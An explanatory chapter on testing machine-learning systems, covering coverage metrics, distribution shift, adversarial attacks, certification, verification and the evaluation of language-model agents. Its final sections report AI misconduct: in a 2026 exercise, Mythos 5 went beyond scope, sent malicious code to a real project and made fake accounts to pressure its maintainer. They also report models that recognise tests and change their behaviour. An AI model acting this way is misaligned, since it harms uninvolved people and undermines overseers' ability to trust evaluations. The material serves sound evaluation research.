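Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a grid like this shows a developer what to fix. But a model that fails on 10% of template sentences containing negation may fail on a different share of real reviews containing it, because real reviews are longer and messier.

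### Neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to judge whether they have tried enough different inputs. For ordinary software, they often use code coverage, the share of the program's code that their tests have run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because almost any input runs all of the code. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage.

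They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small computing unit in a network that produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold during testing. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a small example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a test activates four of six neurons (67%) with a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

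DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues built, starts with an unlabelled picture for which several similar models give the same answer. It then adjusts the picture step by step to make one model's answer differ from the others, while also activating neurons that earlier tests had not activated. Limits on the adjustments, such as allowing only changes in lighting, keep the picture realistic. When the answers differ, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture. The tool found thousands of faults in 15 models, averaging about one a second per model on a laptop. Retraining on the new pictures improved accuracy by up to 3%.

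DeepXplore also searched directly for disagreements, so these results don't show that higher coverage exposed the faults. To test the link, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two algorithms that alter images to fool a model and added a term that increases neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight models that recognise digits or objects or steer cars. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative).

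Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a defect whenever an altered image fooled the model, so their result may not apply to faults that arise in ordinary use. They also say that they found a lack of correlation but do not consider the coverage measure useless. Two other papers also give reasons to doubt the measure. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found in earlier coverage experiments mainly to the search for fooling inputs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports failures that remained after coverage was complete.

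Failures remain because tests can activate every neuron without activating the combination that causes a mistake. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron are both active. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together activate both neurons, but neither picture would reveal the mistake.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate coverage measures, but these have new problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure based on the variance of neurons' outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the larger test suite gets a lower score. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when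 to stop testing. Developers can still use coverage to generate varied inputs, but a high coverage figure is not good evidence that few faults remain.

### Simulating rare scenarios

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to collect data on. Pei and colleagues describe a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, a situation missing from the company's test set. Developers can recreate such situations in a simulator, on a test track or by editing real pictures. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention DeepRoad, which uses a generative model to add rain or snow to ordinary pictures of roads.

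The National Academies recommend dividing a task into scenarios, estimating how severe the harm could be in each, and requiring the risk to stay acceptable for a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. The range matters because the frequencies are uncertain. As an invented example, suppose a car's detector fails in 1 of every 100 foggy scenes and 1 of every 10,000 clear ones. If 1% of scenes are foggy, it fails about twice in 10,000 scenes. In a region where 20% are foggy, the same detector fails about 21 times in 10,000.

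A model may fail a simulated test because of an unrealistic detail that would never appear on the road, or pass because the simulator left out what makes the real scene difficult. The National Academies note that changes such as weather often can't be described as simple alterations to an image. Darkening every pixel doesn't reproduce headlights and long shadows at dusk. Testers can check a simulator by recreating filmed scenes in it and comparing the model's outputs on the two versions. They can't do this for events that nobody has filmed, which are often the reason for using a simulator.

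### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Training starts from random parameter values, and models with different parameters can achieve almost the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return any of these models. The models may use different cues, so they may perform differently once conditions change.

To see how much it matters, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). On ordinary test images, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on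 damaged ones, and accuracy on one kind of damage did not reliably predict accuracy on another. A larger model trained on far more images had the same problem.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a model for diabetic retinopathy. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' AUROCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set of 3,712, and the smaller sample didn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions predicted probabilities about equally accurately for the four familiar types of camera, but their accuracy differed clearly on the new one.

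The variation between versions shows underspecification: the training process left behaviour on the new camera to chance. Poor performance alone would not have shown this, because the training data might have lacked the information needed to handle that camera. Since some versions did better than others, a company can train several and choose the one that does best under changed conditions. It then needs fresh photographs to measure how good that version is, for the same reason as with the 20 versions and the held-out test.

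Retraining therefore puts earlier test results in doubt even if the code, the data and the held-out score all stay the same.

### Whether familiar data predict performance after a shift

External data are often scarce, so developers would like to predict a model's performance in a new place from its performance on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often works for comparing models. In tests of many models under several kinds of shift, including changes in satellite and wildlife images, those that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the shifted data, and the relationship was nearly linear. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

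These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues used models that differed in design, amount of training data and length of training, so their accuracies varied widely. The 50 copies in D'Amour and colleagues' study had almost the same accuracy on familiar images, and the differences were too small to predict much from. A large improvement on familiar data is therefore a reasonable sign of improvement elsewhere, but a difference of a tenth of a point is too small to be one. Even if accuracy on familiar and new data followed a perfect straight line, somebody would have to test a few models at a new site before a developer could predict how far accuracy would drop there.

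More recent work has found a deeper problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight line can result from averaging over very different cases. An invented example shows how. Two models are tried on 100 patients at a new hospital:

| Patients at the new hospital | Model A (better at the old hospital) | Model B |
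|---|---|---|
| 75 patients of one kind | 57 correct (76%) | 60 correct (80%) |
| 25 patients of another kind | 24 correct (96%) | 15 correct (60%) |
| All 100 | 81 correct | 75 correct |

Model A is better on average at both hospitals, as the straight line predicts, but worse for three-quarters of the patients at the new hospital.

MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how Salaudeen looked for such groups in real data by training thousands of models on data from one setting and applying them to another. His algorithm, OODSelect, looks for cases in the second setting that the models with the best scores in the first tend to get wrong. The researchers separated out cases that were simply hard to classify. For chest X-rays, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The size of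 that group makes the result hard to dismiss, even though an algorithm that searches for exceptions will usually find some.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines whether accuracy for the worst-performing subgroup is a better guide to performance after conditions change. It considers data from several sources, such as hospitals, where each source's share of positive cases changes between training and use. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut will then make more mistakes. Across five training runs with different random seeds, worst-subgroup accuracy on familiar data did not strongly correlate with worst-subgroup accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Five runs are few, but the result suggests that a developer who can't test at a new site should at least find out how its patients differ from those in the training data.

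### What a pass establishes

If the eye model passes every test in the plan, the held-out and external results support an estimate of its error rate for patients and cameras like those in the tests. The estimate is only as precise as the number of cases allows, and it applies only to the trained version and alert threshold that were tested. Because the inputs for the behavioural and simulated tests weren't drawn at random from real use, those tests show only that testers looked for certain faults and didn't find them.

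The company could reasonably release the model to clinics that use the cameras it tested. For a clinic with a new camera, the results suggest that the model might work and are a reason to test it locally. Ideally, staff wouldn't see the model's scores during that test, so the scores couldn't influence the diagnoses used to check them. The plan also doesn't cover people who try to fool the model, since they can choose inputs unlike any in its test data.

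## Testing against the worst inputs

An image classifier that gets 99.9% of its test photographs right may still be easy to fool, because an attacker can keep altering one photograph until the classifier gets it wrong. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Raising or lowering each number by up to 8 makes little visible difference, but the number of possible results has about 3,780 digits. If only a tiny fraction of them fool the classifier, random tests will almost certainly miss them all, though a directed search may still find one.

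### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to an original image by some measure of distance and that the model classifies wrongly. The largest distance a tester allows is called the perturbation budget. Without a budget, the test would be pointless because an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat.

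Researchers mostly use two measures of distance, both of which count 255 steps as 1. The first, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a budget of 8/255 allows every number to change by up to 8 steps. The second, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

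### Testing by attack

Testers usually assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and can therefore calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The standard attack moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after the attack.

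This figure is an upper limit because a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, while a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Testing with a weak attack therefore overstates how well a defence works.

Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are far enough apart, the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. This happened with a published CIFAR-10 model, whose gradient was almost entirely zeros. Dividing all of its scores by the same constant changed none of its decisions, but the same attack then worked much better, which showed that the model had been vulnerable all along.

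### Re-testing published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, though none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient.

Some defences first cleaned the image with a step that has no gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through that step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing, which is a good approximation because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original. For defences that altered each image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the six had 0% accuracy under attack, and the other two had 5% and 9%.

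The better of the remaining two was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. A version by Madry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the strongest CIFAR-10 result of the nine.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is too weak. Two of them are that the attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. Other researchers began to accept a defence as sound if none of the signs appeared. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the list doesn't cover every case, so passing it is not conclusive.

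In 2017 almost no researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen recent defences to see whether the better practice had produced better defences. They got past all thirteen without new techniques, and found that most added no robustness. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

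Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they made the selection before attacking anything and reported every result, so they did not simply pick the failures. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so they argue that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Testers of language models also find more failures when they adapt their attacks to the system than when they use a fixed test set.

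### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein automated part of this testing with AutoAttack, a tool that runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of the standard attack that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a measure of error that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third also uses gradients. The fourth relies only on the model's outputs for up to 5,000 altered images, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

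Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare more than 120 models. Developers could tune a defence to beat AutoAttack in particular, so the maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard with the accuracy of ordinary models. These are the top entries in each category (CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1,000 kinds in larger photographs):

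| Images and budget | Accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack is well above the 47% of 2018, but it still misclassifies a quarter of the images. Progress on the leaderboard has stopped for now, since its newest model dates from 2024. The last column somewhat overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models have different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

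A good score against one kind of change doesn't guarantee a good score against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 models with three measures of distance and found failures that testing with a single measure had missed.

### Certified robustness and randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a model is vulnerable, but they can't show that it isn't. A developer needs a certificate for that, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's output for a given image.

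Randomised smoothing produces certificates by taking a vote among noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy. The most frequent answer is the candidate for the top class.
3. Repeat this with 100,000 new copies and count how often the candidate wins. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives this answer for a noisy copy.
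4. If p is above one half, return the answer and certify it within an ℓ2 distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. For p = 0.6, the radius is about 0.13.

The formula works because changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The vote can change only if the top class's probability falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues showed that this probability falls fastest for a classifier whose boundary between classes is a flat surface at right angles to the change. For that classifier, it falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve to the left of z. In the example, a change of size 1.0 could reduce the probability from 99% to 63%, and a change of 1.16 could reduce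 it to 50%. With any other classifier that has the same p, the probability stays at least this high, so the proof holds for a network of any size or design.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, which may still be easy to fool. It is also statistical. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9%, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The number of copies also limits the radius. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 100,000 identical answers show only that p is above about 0.99993, which caps R at about 3.8σ.

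A larger σ allows larger radii, but the noise hides detail that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 gave 67% accuracy on unaltered images, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A vote without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause close votes deliberately, forcing the system to abstain.

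### Formal verification of networks

Formal verification proves properties of a network by reasoning about its arithmetic. The verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take within the budget and calculates, layer by layer, the range each neuron could produce. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

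However, the ranges become too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two neurons both copy it. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over the layers until the result proves nothing. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and checking each half separately halves the extra width but doubles the work. The best tools also track how neurons depend on one another, and they keep splitting until they find a proof, find an adversarial example or run out of time.

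As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had handled networks with at most about 100,000 neuron outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports faster verification on a benchmark of small networks, with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying a property of these networks originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions in the benchmark with a limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47.

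The largest network was VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers (a newer design) with about 70,000 parameters each. The organisers of that benchmark had removed the easy cases. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove, because the network's design and the range of allowed changes also matter.

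Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but they currently give up a great deal of accuracy by doing so. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, one such network had an ordinary accuracy of 57%, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was correct and robust on 35% of test images. The top RobustBench model has an ordinary accuracy of 94% and remains correct under known attacks on 75% of images, but its robustness to other attacks is unproven.

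Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123, but some of those proofs could be false. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and this one contains hardly any known adversarial examples that could expose a false proof. Even a verifier without bugs usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a borderline result may not hold when the network runs.

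### The limits of a certificate

A certificate covers one kind of change. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes them all equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in each. The ImageNet category on RobustBench allows four steps. Moving the camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than either. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues that broke certified defences. A correct proof rules out successful attacks within the limits it covers, so such an attack has to exploit something outside them.

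Each certificate also covers only one image. The 49% that Cohen and colleagues report on ImageNet is a share of the 500 test images they ran the procedure on, and sampling error alone could move it by about four points either way. As an estimate for similar images, it has the same weaknesses as any other test result. A hospital could certify new scans as they arrive, but it would have to run the procedure on each one.

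A certificate shows that small changes to the input won't alter the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Suppose the eye-screening model from the previous section confidently misses retinopathy in photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Smoothing could certify "no retinopathy" with a large radius, and staff who took the certificate as a sign of accuracy would be worse off than without it. Researchers can report certified accuracy only because they know the correct labels of their test images, and those labels aren't yet available for new images when the model is in use.

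### Whether this robustness lowers failures in use

Most changes in a deployed model's inputs happen without an attacker. Ladner and colleagues note that researchers have studied real-world distribution shifts less than artificial limits on input changes. The benchmarks in their competition that do cover such shifts are modest. In one, verifiers proved that a classifier recognises handwritten digits when a second network slants them, but the proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can generate. In another, the allowed camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

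Making a model robust to attack can also increase the total number of mistakes. The top CIFAR-10 model in the table gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong and 24.7% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of unaltered images wrong. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the robust model does less harm overall when attackers have altered more than about 0.8% of the images.

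A filter for banned images might well exceed that threshold, since people have a reason to fool it every day. But they have no reason to stay within a perturbation budget. Changing a few areas a lot, as the stickers on the stop sign did, is a different problem from changing every pixel a little. The eye-screening clinic is probably far below the threshold, because few people gain from a wrong diagnosis, and it would do better to focus on testing new cameras.

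Robust training may be useful even without attackers, because it might make a model less sensitive to other changes. RobustBench's maintainers cite several papers that report benefits such as better generalisation and robustness to unfamiliar changes. These are laboratory results, and they may not carry over to a particular clinic or camera. A developer can check by running the ordinary and robust versions of the model on the same external data and comparing their mistakes.

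## Testing language models and agents

Suppose a company that runs clinical trials adds an assistant, built on a supplier's language model, that answers staff questions about trial procedures, such as when a patient may come for a second visit. The assistant can word a correct answer in many ways, so a tester can't just compare it with an answer key. It may also answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. If the company lets the assistant act, for example by booking the visit, a single task may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can cause errors in later ones. The supplier may also replace the model, and then, as after retraining, earlier test results may no longer hold.

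### Why one success is weak evidence

The company learns very little from seeing the assistant book one visit correctly. At 95% confidence, one success supports only a success rate above 5%, and eight in a row support a rate above about 69%.

An agent that usually succeeds can still be unlikely to succeed every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, eight runs in a row succeed with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Likewise, an agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so they may finish more tasks than this calculation implies.

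Testers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The metric pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k counts it only if all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@8 of 94% and a pass^8 of less than 0.01%. Pass@k makes sense if something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a program that tests code. Staff who ask the trial assistant a question get one answer and may act on it, so the company should look at pass^k.

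Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few, which an average success rate does not. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The company could use the second agent for nine tasks and leave the tenth to people, but it couldn't predict which of the first agent's runs would fail.

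Repeating tests is just as important when searching for harmful behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A tester who looked at only one of those runs, picked at random, would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

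### Automated graders and their errors

Most companies can't pay people to read thousands of answers, so they use automated graders. The simplest ones search for a required fact or a forbidden phrase. They make obvious mistakes, such as accepting an answer that begins with a refusal and then gives the forbidden advice. For open-ended text, testers often use another language model to judge the answers. A judge model can handle different wordings, but it may lack the information needed to detect an error, or it may score an answer higher because the tone is confident.

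Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and a judge model catches 90% of the harmful answers but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. People can recheck the 1,089 flagged answers, but to find the ten harmful ones the judge missed, they would have to read the other 98,911.

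A tester can have experts grade a random sample, use it to estimate the judge's error rates, and correct the result. The correction is sensitive to small errors in these estimates when failures are rare. If the tester in this example estimated that the judge flagged 0.9% of harmless answers when it actually flagged 1%, the corrected rate would be about twice the true one.

### Faulty tests and contamination in SWE-bench Verified

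Programming looks easier to grade because a computer can run the agent's code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the original programmers fixed it. The grader then runs hidden tests to check that the agent's fix works and doesn't break the rest of the program. Experts chose the 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three people, to exclude problems with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

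OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way. One of these tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected working repairs that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

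The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed. Problems whose tests accept wrong repairs would mostly be among those o3 solved.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the later software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of some descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification code.

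Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't cancel out. A model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the function name that a faulty test requires, so it can pass where a better programmer would fail. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, and the benchmark can't measure how much of that rise came from better programming.

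OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It also called for more tasks that experts write privately. The clinical trial company can easily write questions about its own procedures, keep them unpublished and make sure that the supplier doesn't train on them.

### Retesting when the supplier changes the model

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a set of tests for assistants like this one, organised by risk:

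| Risk | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Ask questions for which experts have listed the facts that an answer must contain |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Ask for a diagnosis, which the assistant should refuse to give |
| Privacy and security | Plant invented patient names in the documents and try to extract them |
| Bias | Ask pairs of questions that differ only in, say, the patient's age |
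| Instability | Rerun a fixed set of important cases after every change |
| Deliberate misuse | Try to make the assistant break its rules, and turn each successful attack into a permanent test |

The company would rerun the fixed set whenever the model, its instructions or the way it retrieves documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The grader checks whether the new answers still meet the requirements, even if the wording has changed.

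Random variation makes the comparison harder. If the assistant passes each of 200 cases 98% of the time, it will pass all 200 in only about 2% of attempts, even if nothing has changed. The company therefore needs to run the old version several times to learn how many failures are normal. It should also rerun the tests on a schedule, as Zhou recommends, because a supplier may not announce every change. Answers can also get worse without a new model version, as some of Claude's did in 2025 because of a chip fault.

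Zhou based the framework on existing research and on experience with an assistant for a clinical research platform. The case for it so far rests on reasoning about how it would reduce risk. The paper gives examples of failures but doesn't report how many the tests caught or whether they prevented any harm. The framework sets no pass marks, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

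A fixed set of tests also misses failures that nobody thought to test for. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents and company reports. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Bajaj also describes an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer looked normal. It told a grieving passenger he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, and no part of the system compared this answer with the airline's policy.

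The 53% is a rough figure. Bajaj alone judged whether each incident was silent. A second rater classified only the type of failure, in a sample of 20 incidents, and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. The sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software. Failures that nobody has discovered are missing, so the true share of silent failures could be higher. But court cases tend to involve failures that went unnoticed long enough to do damage, which could make the figure too high.

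### Models that recognise a test

Even with private questions, an accurate grader and many runs, a test can misrepresent how a model will behave in use if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. The model may behave better than usual when a situation appears to be a test of its conduct, or worse when the situation appears to be a simulation in which its actions cause no real harm.

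Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is available to all users. Anthropic's audit used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped each transcript. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

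cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because nobody can correct the audit's results without such an estimate. Looking only at the other 57% of transcripts wouldn't solve the problem. If the most dangerous scenarios are also the easiest to recognise as tests, the remaining ones are the milder ones.

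In the worst of the nine AISI runs, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but instead it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom it described as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay.

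An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. Testers who only ask a model what it should do may therefore get far more reassuring results than those who let it act.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it mainly gave in its reasoning when it didn't (a stated reason may not be the real one):

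| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
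| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it might have attacked if the obstacles had been smaller. The newer Claude models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because these models considered that they might be in a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

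GPT-6 Astra's result could instead overstate how often it would attack in an exercise it took to be real, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. The original incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking a real person.

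### Harm caused by testing

The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. But the test had exposed someone to an attack without their consent. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

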